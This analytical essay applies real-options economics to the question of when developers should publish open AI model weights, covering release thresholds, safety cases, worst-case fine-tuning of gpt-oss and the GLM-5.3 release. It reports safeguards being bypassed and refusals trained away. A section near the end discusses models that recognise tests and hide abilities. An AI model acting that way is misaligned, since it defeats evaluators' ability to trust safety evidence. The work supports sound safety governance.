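For a model release, V would be the expected benefit and I the expected irreversible harm. The ordinary net present value rule is then a hurdle of 1, because it requires only that expected benefit exceed expected harm. For published weights, the 5.5% threshold implies a hurdle of 1.9, meaning that the expected benefit is 1.9 times the expected harm, and the 1.1% threshold implies a hurdle of 10. The hurdle of 10 is so high because the developer learns everything by waiting one period, which forgoes only a tenth of the model's total discounted benefit. A hurdle of 2 would correspond to odds of 18 to 1 in the example, or about 94.7% confidence.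 That translation is rough, because the formula describes a value that keeps changing, whereas some of the uncertainty about a model concerns fixed facts that nobody has discovered yet.

A board couldn't look up its own hurdle, because nobody has measured the volatility or payout rate of a model release. AI models become obsolete quickly, so much of their benefit comes early and the payout rate could be very high. At a payout rate of 50%, with the other figures unchanged, the hurdle falls to 1.04 and there is almost no reason to wait. But if volatility is also 100%, the hurdle goes back up to about 2.

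### The hurdle applied to sugar beet

Economists have applied this hurdle to genetically modified crops, whose release may also be hard to reverse. In *Biodiversity versus Transgenic Sugar Beet*, Demont, Wesseler and Tollens (2003) asked whether the European Union's de facto moratorium on these crops, which began in 1998, was justified for a sugar beet that tolerates weedkiller. The beet would probably make weed control cheaper, but its pollen could carry the new gene to wild relatives. Nobody had a reliable figure for this harm, so Demont and colleagues calculated the largest irreversible harm that the benefits could justify. They divided the reversible benefits by the hurdle and added the irreversible benefits, such as avoiding some lasting damage from pesticides.

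They estimated hurdles from changes in farmers' profit margins between 1973 and 1995. The hurdles ranged from 1.25 to 1.82 in countries well suited to beet, such as France and Germany, and from 2.10 to 3.69 in less suitable ones, such as Spain and Finland. For the EU as a whole, the greatest tolerable irreversible harm was €121 per hectare of modified beet per year. This totals €103 million a year, or about €1 per household. The reversible benefits lost through the moratorium were about €169 million a year.

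The moratorium was therefore justified if the average household valued the irreversible harm at about €1 a year or more. Demont and colleagues doubted that households would value it at less, which favours the moratorium. But in a separate chapter, *Irreversible costs and benefits of transgenic crops*, Demont, Wesseler and Tollens reported the same range of tolerable harm, €50 to €212 per hectare depending on the country, and doubted that the environmental cost would exceed it, which favours release. The calculation reduced the dispute to the size of the irreversible harm, but the researchers who made it leaned towards different answers.

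Their method would need changes before anyone used it for AI. It treated the irreversible harm as known and estimated volatility from farm profits. With open weights, much of the uncertainty is about the harm, so a hurdle based on the volatility of AI companies' revenue would reflect the wrong uncertainty.

### Does "irreversible" add anything once all the harm is counted?

A sceptic could object that irreversible harm is simply harm that lasts a long time. If published weights will do damage for decades, an analyst can include all of that damage in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Giving irreversibility extra weight would then count the same damage twice.

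We can test this with the release example. Suppose the probability of harm is 8%, and both the benefit and the harm last indefinitely. Publishing now has an expected payoff of 0.20 in every period, so its net present value is 0.20/(1 − 0.9) = 2. This is positive, so the developer should publish under the ordinary rule. But if the developer waits one period and then publishes only if the model is benign, the expected payoff is 0.9 × 0.92/(1 − 0.9) = 8.28. Waiting is worth more than four times as much as publishing now, even though the value of publishing now already accounts for all future harm.

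Counting all the future harm doesn't change the ordinary rule's threshold. The benefits of a benign model last as long as the harms of a harmful one, so a longer horizon multiplies both by the same amount. The break-even probability is 10% whether the model's effects last one period or forever. Kaplow makes the general point about high stakes in criminal trials, where multiplying the consequences on both sides by a common factor doesn't change which decision is better.

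The drop from 10% to 1.1% comes entirely from the chance to learn. A developer that can postpone the decision but will learn nothing gets the same payoff later, reduced by discounting, so it should publish now at any probability below 10%. In Traeger's terms, the 8.28 from waiting consists of a simple option value of 1.8 and a quasi-option value of 6.48. The sceptic would be right if the developer had to publish now or never.

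This argument justifies the higher bar only while the developer expects to learn more. A developer that puts the probability of harm at 8% should hold back during that time. If it then runs its tests, learns nothing and expects no further evidence, the threshold returns to 10% and it should publish the same model on the same evidence. The 98.9% figure is a standard for releasing now, so a board that made it a permanent requirement for open weights would need another reason, such as risk aversion or an expectation that useful evidence will keep arriving.

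## When does irreversibility give no reason to wait?

Most real tests reveal some of the truth about a model, but not all of it. Let q be the chance that a period of waiting exposes a harmful model. How much extra confidence irreversibility requires depends on q, how long the harm lasts and, in some cases, whether the developer can vary the scale of the release.

### How much must the wait teach?

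Suppose again that a published model goes on doing good or harm indefinitely. Publishing now brings an expected payoff of (1 − p)B − pH in every period. A developer that waits one period gives up the first of these payoffs. From the second period on, it gets the same benefits from a benign model, but it has a chance q of avoiding the harm from a harmful one. One unit in every later period is worth D = δ/(1 − δ) today, which is 0.9/0.1 = 9. Publishing now is therefore better only if

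(1 − p)B − pH > qpHD

Solving for p gives the release threshold:

p* = B/(B + H(1 + qD))

With B = 1 and H = 9, the threshold is 10% when q is 0, as for the hosted model, and 1.1% when q is 1, as for a published model whose harm never ends. When q is 0.2, the threshold is 1/26.2, or 3.8%. If the model matters for only two periods, δ replaces D and the threshold falls much less.

| Chance that waiting exposes a harmful model (q) | Threshold, two periods | Threshold, indefinite effects |
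|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 9.6% | 7.1% |
| 0.2 | 8.6% | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 7.1% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 5.5% | 1.1% |

If the developer would learn nothing by waiting, irreversibility therefore doesn't justify a higher standard of proof, but the developer doesn't have to learn much for waiting to be worthwhile. At an 8% probability of harm, it loses 0.20 by waiting and gains 6.48q, so it should wait if q is above about 3%. If the model matters for only two periods, q has to be above 31%. Someone arguing against waiting can therefore dispute the claim that the harm will last, as well as the quality of the tests.

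These figures assume that the tests never flag a benign model. If they instead flag 20% of harmful models and 5% of benign ones, and the developer never releases a flagged model, the threshold rises from 3.8% to 5.4%, because waiting then risks losing a benign model permanently. If the tests flagged both kinds equally often, they would provide no information, and the threshold would return to 10%.

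A developer can also wait more than once. Suppose each period brings a new 20% chance of exposing a harmful model. A developer that sees an 8% chance its model is harmful starts with odds of 11.5 to 1 that the model is benign, and needs 25.2 to 1 to publish. Each period without a bad finding multiplies the odds by 1/0.8, or 1.25, so after four such periods they reach 28 to 1 and it should publish. If it merely repeats the same tests each period, it learns something only in the first. It should then publish at odds of 14.4 to 1, because only 9 to 1 is required when there is nothing left to learn. So a board that wants a long hold needs a new source of evidence for each extension.

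### Why only bad news counts

In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) derived the same rule for a firm deciding when to make an irreversible investment. The firm should invest now only if the loss from delay exceeds the probability that next period's information will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of that mistake. In the release example, the loss from delay is 0.20, the probability of a revealed mistake is 0.08q, and the size of the mistake is the 81 units of harm still to come.

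This rule doesn't take good news into account, and Maoz (2004) explains why in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*. If things turn out well, a firm that invested at once and a firm that waited both collect the profits from then on, so those profits can't favour either choice. The firms' results differ only before the good news arrives, or if it never does. Maoz concludes that a regulation that cuts only the very highest profits makes a project less valuable, but doesn't change how profitable it has to be before a firm should start.

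Suppose a benign model might turn out to be worth 10 per period from the second period on, instead of 1. This makes the model much more valuable but doesn't change the threshold, because a developer that waits one period still collects the 10. So a developer can't justify publishing today by what its model might achieve in later years unless it shows that a delay would reduce those achievements. If a model is too risky to publish on present evidence, the chance of good news is the reason to keep testing it instead of abandoning it, but it isn't a reason to publish before the news arrives.

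Bernanke also found that the decision to wait depends on how much evidence lies behind an estimate, as well as on the estimate itself. He describes an investor whose beliefs are like an urn of white and black marbles. The share of white marbles is the investor's estimate of the chance that an observation will be favourable, and each new observation adds a white or black marble. If nine of 10 marbles are white, one black marble lowers the estimate from 90% to 82%. If 900 of 1,000 are white, the estimate falls only to 89.9%. The investor with 1,000 marbles has less to learn from the next observation and should invest more now. By the same reasoning, a developer that is 92% confident in a minor update to a well-studied model may have little reason to wait, while one that is equally confident in a new kind of model may have much more.

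### All-or-nothing releases

In the example, better information always strengthens the case for waiting. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, asked when this is true in general. He compared two decision-makers who have the same beliefs today but expect different amounts of information before their next decision. One source of information counts as better than another if every decision-maker, whatever their problem, would do at least as well with the first as with the second.

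Epstein first considered a choice with only two options. The decision-maker can commit completely, which also fixes the later decision, or hold back. Anyone who would hold back when expecting poorer information would also hold back when expecting better information. Better information can't lower the value of holding back, because the decision-maker can use it in the later decision, and it doesn't change the value of committing, because no decision remains. This holds for any probabilities and any attitude to risk.

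Publishing the weights of a finished model is this kind of choice. With one qualification, none of the theoretical exceptions economists have found since then apply to it. Epstein, like Fisher and Hanemann, assumed that information arrives whatever the decision-maker does. If the developer can learn some things only by deploying the model, it may learn less by holding back, and the proof no longer holds.

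### Releases that come in sizes

Other decisions about AI are a matter of degree. A company chooses how many customers may use a hosted model, and a government could choose how many open-weight releases to permit in a year. For such decisions, expecting better information later can justify doing more today, even if the step is irreversible.

Epstein's general theorem gives a condition for each direction. Let x be the scale of today's action, and let J be the best payoff the decision-maker can expect later, given x and their beliefs at that time. The slope of J with respect to x measures how slightly more action today changes that later payoff.

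- If this slope is a concave function of later beliefs at the best x, better information never raises today's action.
- If the slope is a convex function of later beliefs, better information never lowers today's action.
- If it is neither, the answer depends on the particular information, and Epstein shows that examples exist in both directions.

Better information spreads the decision-maker's possible later beliefs more widely around the same average. This wider spread lowers the expected return on today's action if that return is a concave function of those beliefs, and raises it if the function is convex.

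Two of Epstein's examples show how much the setting matters. In one, a planner decides how much farmland to pave for highways, and paved land can't become farmland again. The more the planner expects to learn about the value of farms, the less it should pave now. In the other, a person divides their wealth between spending and saving over three periods and expects to learn about the return on savings. Spending can't be undone either, but the prospect of better information is a reason to save more only if the person's relative risk aversion, a standard measure of how much they dislike proportional gambles, is below 1. Above 1, they should save less, because better information will let them manage their savings more effectively, so they can worry less about the future and spend more today.

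In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, Ulph and Ulph (1997) showed that even the simplest model of warming satisfies neither of Epstein's conditions, so his theorem can't be used to determine whether the prospect of learning more justifies deeper cuts in emissions now. They derived another condition under which it does. But in a working-paper version, they also adapted an empirical model of warming and found that for most parameter values, the prospect of learning more justified smaller cuts now.

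*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) gives the most precise conditions under which irreversibility is no reason to wait. In its model, people consume a substance now and later, and the damage depends on the total that has accumulated. Consumption can't be negative, so people can't later remove what is already there. Gollier and colleagues thought society was unlikely ever to want negative emissions of greenhouse gases. If it never does, the irreversibility doesn't restrict anyone, because smaller emissions later can make up for larger ones now.

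The effect of learning then depends on two features of people's preferences. Absolute risk aversion, A, measures how much they dislike risk. Absolute prudence, P, measures how much a riskier future makes them save. If v is the utility they get from consumption, then A = −v″/v′ and P = −v‴/v″. Gollier and colleagues found that better information reduces consumption today if and only if

P ≥ 2A

This result covers risks that are small or have only two possible outcomes. For larger and more complicated risks, the proof establishes a direction only for a standard family of utility functions, where the condition is that a parameter γ lies between 0 and 1. When γ is relative risk aversion, A is γ/c and P is (γ + 1)/c at consumption c, so P ≥ 2A means that γ is at most 1. This condition is little help in practice, because published estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100.

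Their simulations separate this effect from irreversibility. With γ at 0.5, raising information from none to the highest level cut today's consumption from 10 to 4 if people could undo that consumption later, and to less than 2 if they couldn't. With γ at 2, more information raised consumption if people could undo it, and had mixed effects if they couldn't. Irreversibility pushed towards caution in both cases, but with γ at 2 it worked against people's willingness to take more risk now because they expected to manage it better later.

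Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) replied in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that economists had exaggerated the exceptions. They argued that P ≥ 2A is sufficient but not necessary for learning to favour caution, so a decision-maker who fails the condition might still have reason to hold back. The two positions are closer than they look, because Gollier and colleagues were asking what would guarantee caution in every situation of a given kind, and caution can be right in most cases without that guarantee. Narain and colleagues accepted that the effect fails in Epstein's savings example. Using simulations, they traced the failure to a strong wish to keep consumption even from one period to the next, not to risk aversion itself.

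The original result also applies to a choice of scale if benefits and harms are proportional to it, because the best choice is then all or nothing. The exceptions could matter for a regulator concerned about the accumulated harm from many releases. If it expected much better information soon and could offset today's releases by allowing fewer later, it might reasonably permit more now. That argument wouldn't apply to a single model so dangerous that no later restriction could make up for its release.

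### When prevention is irreversible too

Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, pointed out that spending on prevention can be as hard to undo as damage. A society that expects to learn more about warming may want to emit less now in case the damage proves severe and lasting, but it may also want to spend less on pollution control in case the damage proves mild and the equipment useless. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, give the example of replacing coal power plants with gas ones, a cost that society cannot recover. They found no simple answer when uncertainty about the stock of pollution is small, but found that society should cut emissions immediately when that uncertainty is large enough.

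AI developers also have costs they can't recover. Suppose a developer could make its model safe by retraining it without dangerous material, at a cost of 1.5, and that the model's effects last indefinitely. A safe model brings 1 per period, worth 10 in total, so retraining and publishing now is worth 8.5. Publishing the original model now is worth 2. If the developer had to choose today, it should retrain. But if waiting one period will reveal whether the model is harmful, the developer can retrain only if it needs to. Waiting is worth 0.9 × (10 − 0.08 × 1.5) = 8.89, so it should wait. It should retrain now only if retraining costs less than about 1.08.

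The prospect of learning has therefore made the developer spend less on safety today, as Kolstad's argument predicts. But it hasn't made the developer publish the untreated model, because the developer can postpone both the safety spending and the release. A society deciding about power plants can't do this, since the old plants keep emitting while it waits. For AI, the two kinds of irreversibility conflict similarly when a dangerous model is already in circulation and hospitals or banks have to decide whether to pay for defences they may not need. Before release, the two kinds conflict only if the safety spending can't wait.

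### Isn't every choice irreversible?

Sunstein, whose 2008 paper recounted the redwood example, raised a more basic objection. Time runs in one direction, so almost any decision is irreversible in some sense. If a developer withholds a model in March, its users permanently lose that month's benefits. If irreversibility alone justified special caution, it would justify caution about both releasing the model and withholding it. Sunstein concluded that the word needs a more definite meaning, and distinguished the loss of future flexibility from the loss of something so distinctive that nothing can replace it.

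This is a good objection to a rule that sorts decisions into reversible and irreversible ones, but it is less of a problem for a calculation that measures what each choice makes permanent. The release example already counts the lost month as a permanent loss of 1 if the model is benign. It compares this with a harm of 9, also permanent, that may recur every month and add up to 90.

The cost of reversal also varies. Saphores and Carr call a decision irreversible when it is very costly to reverse, and the OECD notes that there are many gradations. People who clear a primary forest may be able to grow a secondary one that looks similar, though its ecology will differ. Narain and colleagues give an exact way to compare positions, which they credit to Jones and Ostroy: one position is more flexible than another if it leaves more alternatives within reach for any given budget. By this measure,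 hosting a model is more flexible than publishing it.

A publisher may still be able to prevent some of the later harm by getting hosting sites to remove the model and by warning likely victims. If it can prevent a share r of that harm, qD in the formula for the release threshold becomes q(1 − r)D. If waiting would certainly expose a harmful model, the threshold is 1.1% when the publisher can prevent none of the later harm, 2.0% when it can prevent half, and 5.5% when it can prevent 90%. At 100% it returns to 10%, even though every copy of the file still exists. People who disagree about whether open weights are "really" irreversible would therefore do better to argue about the size of r. Only a very effective response raises the threshold much, since a publisher that could prevent half of the later harm would still need to be 98% confident that its model is not harmful before releasing it.

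## Can evidence gathered before release meet a higher standard?

The developer in the release example needs 98.9% confidence when harm could last indefinitely. Reaching that level from 92% requires a clean test result that is about eight times as likely from a benign model as from a harmful one. If the tests never raise a false alarm, they have to catch at least 87% of harmful models. Developers may manage this for models with little dangerous ability. It is much harder for more capable models, because the remaining safety arguments mostly depend on controls that publication removes.

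### The claim and the confidence in it

The risk that a safety case claims is separate from a reader's confidence in that claim. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster whose predictions of sun are wrong one time in 20. When the forecaster predicts a sunny day, confidence in that forecast is 95%. The same distinction applies when the claim itself contains a probability.

Developers can justify more confidence in a safety claim by making the claim weaker. For example, the claim that a model poses no cyber risk is hard to support, but a board can have more confidence in the weaker claim that losses above some amount are very unlikely.

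A very low risk estimate offers little reassurance if the argument behind it may be wrong. Suppose the board is 95% confident in the argument and thinks that half of all models whose safety arguments fail are harmful. The probability of harm is then about 2.5%, whether the developer claimed a risk of one in ten thousand or one in ten million. That is more than twice the 1.1% threshold for a model whose harm never ends. The board would need to be almost 98% confident in the argument for the probability to fall below the threshold.

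### How small doubts add up

In February 2025 Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify this kind of confidence using Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's general method for safety cases. The developer first builds a positive case, in which evidence supports small claims that together imply larger ones. Critics then look for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt any part of the case, and the developer has to answer them or change the system. Finally, the developer records any remaining doubts and decides whether they are acceptable. Barrett and colleagues recommend that some critics come from outside the company, citing a missile defence system whose outside reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch.

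They applied the method to a fragment of a hypothetical case about cyber misuse. Its main claim is that the company would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. Three smaller claims support it:

- Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day.
- The company revises its safety case within five days of detection.
- The company takes the model offline within one day of finding that the case no longer holds.

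Each of these three claims needs good evidence and an assumption that the evidence is relevant, for example that a shutdown drill resembles a real emergency. The main claim also assumes that the company takes the three steps in order and without delay. It holds only if all seven of these conditions are met.

If the parts are independent, the confidence in the main claim is the product of the confidence in each. Suppose every part has the same probability x and the board wants 95% overall:

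x⁷ = 0.95, so x = 0.9927

A more cautious method adds up the doubts, because the chance that at least one part fails can't exceed the sum of their separate chances of failing:

7(1 − x) = 0.05, so x = 0.9929

Under both methods, each part needs a probability of about 99.3%. Overall confidence is much lower with more ordinary figures. Barrett and colleagues gave the evidence for the three smaller claims illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%. Once they included the assumptions, multiplying the probabilities gave 20% and the cautious method gave zero.

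The next table extends the product calculation to a higher standard and a larger case.

| Number of parts | Confidence needed in each for 95% overall | Confidence needed in each for 98.9% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.27% | 99.84% |
| 70 | 99.93% | 99.98% |

Barrett and colleagues expected that even 99.3% would be very hard to reach for claims about uncertain future events. But these figures are better for finding weak points in an argument than for measuring how safe a system is. Each added claim lowers the total, even when it makes the argument more thorough, and Bloomfield and Rushby attach little significance to the absolute values. Many practitioners distrust such numbers altogether. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, only one of whom had a positive view of quantitative methods.

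The fragment also assumes that the company can switch the model off. For published weights, the third claim has a probability of zero, so the product is also zero, however good the other evidence is.

### Independent lines of argument

A developer can reach high confidence more easily if it has several separate arguments for the same claim. Suppose it has two arguments, each of which would be enough alone and has an 80% chance of being sound. If their errors are independent, there is a 4% chance that both are unsound, so the developer can be 96% confident in the claim. A third independent argument of the same strength raises this to 99.2%.

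Independence is hard to achieve, though. Suppose all three arguments assume that the testers got the model to show its full ability, and that this assumption has a 95% chance of being true. Confidence falls to 0.95 × 0.992, or 94.2%. Further arguments that share the assumption cannot raise confidence above 95%.

Barrett and colleagues give a formula for how much a second piece of evidence, E₂, adds to a first, E₁, in support of a claim C:

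P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

A second piece of evidence adds most if it would be surprising given the first alone but expected if the claim is true. Suppose a board is 90% confident that a model is safe after a first test. A safe model would pass a second test 95% of the time, and an unsafe model that had passed the first would pass the second 30% of the time. A pass on the second test then raises the board's confidence to 96.6%. If the second test is so similar to the first that the unsafe model would pass it 90% of the time, a pass raises confidence to only 90.5%. A developer with limited time should therefore prefer a new kind of test to a larger version of an old one.

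### What clean trials can show

A long run of trials without a failure is the simplest evidence of safety. If a model fails in a share f of trials, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, a developer needs enough trials that a model with that failure rate would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 3,000

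To show with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below a given limit, a developer needs roughly three divided by that limit in trials without a failure. For a limit of one in a thousand, that is about 3,000 trials. Raising the confidence to 98.9% increases the number to about 4,500, while keeping it at 95% and lowering the limit to one in a million increases the number to about 3 million. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 4,700 trials in total to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand.

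This kind of confidence means that a clean run is at least 20 times as likely from a model that never fails as from one that fails once in 1,000 trials. It isn't the probability that the model is safe. If the only alternative to a benign model were one that fails that often, a clean run would be more than enough to raise a developer's probability that the model is benign from 92% to 98.9%. But a harmful model might fail only once in 100,000 trials. It would pass 3,000 trials about 97% of the time, so a clean run would barely help distinguish it from a benign model. After publication, it would fail about ten times in every million uses.

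Littlewood and Strigini examined this problem for critical software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Some aircraft software must fail less than once in a billion hours. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years on one machine. Littlewood and Strigini also showed that, for someone with no other information, software that has run for a given time without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. Combining tests with other evidence helped, but not enough to demonstrate the required reliability.

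All of these figures assume that the trials are a random sample of later use. Attackers instead search for the rare request that works, then repeat it and share it. They can also modify published weights, in which case the earlier trials were run on a different model.

### OpenAI's attempt at a worst case

In 2025 OpenAI tried to address the risk of modification by attacking its own model. On July 11 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would postpone an open-weight model, due the following week, to run more safety tests. He said care was needed because weights cannot be taken back once released. OpenAI published the model, gpt-oss, on August 5.

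Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but couldn't build a similar model from scratch. They then retrained gpt-oss as this attacker might, producing versions that almost never refused a request and making the model as capable as they could in biology and hacking. They compared these versions with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

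On OpenAI's four biology tests, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the others. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training in that skill. On four outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it was about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1. In hacking, it scored below o3 on every test, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model did not reach the High level in either field, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

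This is much better evidence than a count of how often the released version refuses bad requests. But it shows only what OpenAI's attackers achieved, which is an upper limit on what others could do only if OpenAI's attempt was stronger than theirs will be. That was plausible in August 2025, because OpenAI used its best training methods, but it becomes less plausible as outsiders' methods improve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools were basic. They also didn't modify the rival open models, so they may have overstated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had.

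OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise the method, including the non-profit evaluator METR. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI says it adopted nine. The review was narrow because OpenAI wanted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days and didn't ask METR whether it should release the weights. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't disclose them, so outsiders can see the results but not what result would have stopped the release.

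### What publishers did in 2026

The case for releasing gpt-oss was what safety researchers call an inability argument: the model can't cause the harm in question, whatever anyone does with it. Barrett and colleagues expected this kind of argument to become inadequate as models improve. A developer would then need a control argument, which is that safeguards will prevent the harm a model is capable of causing. A company that hosts its model can make that argument, but one that releases the weights mostly can't, because users can remove the safeguards.

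The inability argument for hacking has since become much weaker for the best open models. Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights because the model had become better than planned at finding security flaws, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3*. Z.ai reported a score of 54.4 on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit such flaws, compared with 24.4 for GLM-5.2 two months earlier. The company added two weeks of safety evaluation, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), and published the weights on August 28.

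A month later, a team at Anthropic, which sells competing models, published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The team found that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Two weeks of evaluation evidently didn't produce robust safeguards. Moonshot had likewise released Kimi K3 soon after government testers reported weaknesses in its safeguards.

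So far the consequences may have been mild. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by October 6, 39 days after the model's publication, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. By the rule of three, 39 days without such an attack rule out, at 95% confidence, only a rate above one every 13 days. Even this assumes that victims would know which model the attackers had used. The lack of publicly attributed attacks is some evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but little evidence about the next few years.

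Tests like OpenAI's worst-case study appear to be rare. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight model families from 2025. Only OpenAI reported testing deliberately modified versions, and no developer mentioned training a model to resist tampering. Some may have done such work without reporting it, but if the burden of proof is on the developer, unreported tests do little to meet it.

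### Versions that do not exist yet

A publisher can't withdraw the weights if its safety case later fails, so the original case has to cover versions that other people will make. Tse and colleagues therefore tell developers to assess the most that a well-resourced outsider could get out of the weights, not just the model as released.

Outsiders who might use or modify a released model can be divided into four groups: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the original developer's. The groups can't be assessed separately, because a professional team can modify a model and publish the result for ordinary users. Even if a test shows that novices can't remove a safeguard themselves, they may still get a version without it. METR noted a similar gap in the gpt-oss study, which didn't cover the case of a biology company heavily retraining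 the model for its own purposes and then publishing the new weights.

Zhang proposes that developers describe the attackers they have in mind before testing, much as medical researchers register a trial plan in advance. The description would cover six attributes, including money, prior knowledge and time. This would make it harder to choose a convenient attacker after seeing the results. Developers still wouldn't know which attackers will exist in three years, and to be honest in their safety case, they might have to treat some of that uncertainty as permanent.

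A developer must test what its model can do with information supplied by users or tools, as well as what it learned in training. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment with a model whose training left it without knowledge of biological threats. The model could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the answers.

Developers of closed models struggle with such questions too. Zhang reports that in February 2026, even after extensive tests, Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. But Anthropic could respond to later evidence by restricting access to the model.

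### Safeguards that survive publication

A publisher could partly replace the missing control argument with safeguards that are hard to remove from the weights. Researchers have made the most progress by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Tse and colleagues report that models trained this way resist harmful retraining far better than models patched afterwards, and perform just as well on unrelated tasks.

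The results of filtering training data vary by subject and developer. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best for removing a whole area of science, and less well for narrow topics or attitudes such as a willingness to refuse. OpenAI's filtering had little visible effect. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained on about twice as much biology data. Nobody knows how well filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

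Safeguards that developers add after the main training are weaker. Casper and colleagues found that papers proposing new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. But when other researchers attacked the defences, the best held for only several hundred steps of retraining. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats this finding. A board should therefore discount a developer's own estimate of how durable its safeguards are until outsiders have attacked them. Even a defence that survives thousands of steps may delay an attacker by only minutes.

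Better measurement would help. *TamperBench* (2026) attributes the field's unreliable results to researchers using different attacks, assumptions about attackers and measures of success. It offers a common set of tests, which its developers ran on 21 open-weight models with nine kinds of attack. Bengio and colleagues, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, still list the real-world effectiveness of such safeguards as a key gap in the evidence.

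Even an imperfect safeguard can affect the decision. In the release example, a safeguard that reliably halved the harm would raise the threshold for a model whose harm lasts indefinitely from 1.1% to 2.2%. The developer would still need to be almost 98% confident that the model was benign, and would need good evidence that the safeguard would last as long as the copies.

### Models that recognise tests

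Tse and colleagues warn that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model might then behave well or hide an ability because it is being tested. METR had asked OpenAI to report which failures came from refusal and which from a lack of ability. OpenAI's method of training a model to stop refusing reduces one version of this problem, since the model is less likely to score badly because it refused, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will show everything it can do.

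Suppose a test would catch 90% of harmful models if none of them recognised it as a test. With no false alarms, a clean result is then ten times as likely from a benign model as from a harmful one, which is enough to raise the developer's confidence that the model is benign from 92% to 98.9%. If half of harmful models recognise the test and behave well during it, the test catches only 45%, the ratio falls to 1.8, and the developer ends up about 95% confident. Repeating the test wouldn't help much, because the models that recognised it the first time would probably do so again. Even if the test caught every harmful model that didn't recognise it, the ratio would be only 2, so the developer would need a different kind of evidence to reach 98.9%.

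## What does waiting cost, and can delay do permanent harm too?

In the release example, a developer that waits one period loses only a benefit of 1, and only if its model is benign. That is why the release threshold is as low as 1.1% when the harm from a bad model never ends. Opponents of delay argue that these numbers understate the loss from waiting, because the benefits are much larger or because people permanently lose some things during the wait.

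### How large would the loss have to be?

Harm that never ends totals 90 in the example, so the threshold is B/(B + 90), where B is, as before, only the benefit lost during the wait. The threshold would return to the 10% that applies to a hosted model only if the benefit were ten times larger, since 10/(10 + 90) = 10%. The good a benign model does in each period would then exceed the damage a harmful one does.

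A permanent loss needs its own term. Let L be the present value of everything that one period of waiting destroys for good, whether or not the model turns out to be harmful. Publishing now is better than waiting if

(1 − p)B + L > pH/(1 − δ)

which gives a threshold of

p* = (B + L)/(B + H/(1 − δ))

If L is 5, the threshold is 6/91, or 6.6%.

| Benefit per period (B) | Permanent loss from waiting (L) | Release threshold |
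|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0 | 5.3% |
| 10 | 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.2% |
| 1 | 5 | 6.6% |
| 1 | 8.1 | 10% |

An L of 5 is a big loss, equal to half of what a benign model is worth over its whole life, or to losing 0.5 in every period forever. Even so, a developer that puts the probability of harm at 8% should wait, because L would have to exceed 6.28 to change its decision. L also includes only losses that the delay itself causes. If customers use a worse product during a six-month hold and switch when the weights come out, they lose six months of benefit, which B already includes.

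Short waits give up little expected benefit. Suppose a period is a year and the developer considers holding the model for two weeks, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. At an 8% probability of harm, the hold gives up about 0.035 in expected benefit, while the expected harm ahead is 7.2. If the hold has even a 1% chance of exposing a harmful model, it prevents an expected 0.072 in harm, about twice the benefit lost.

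### The July 2026 dispute

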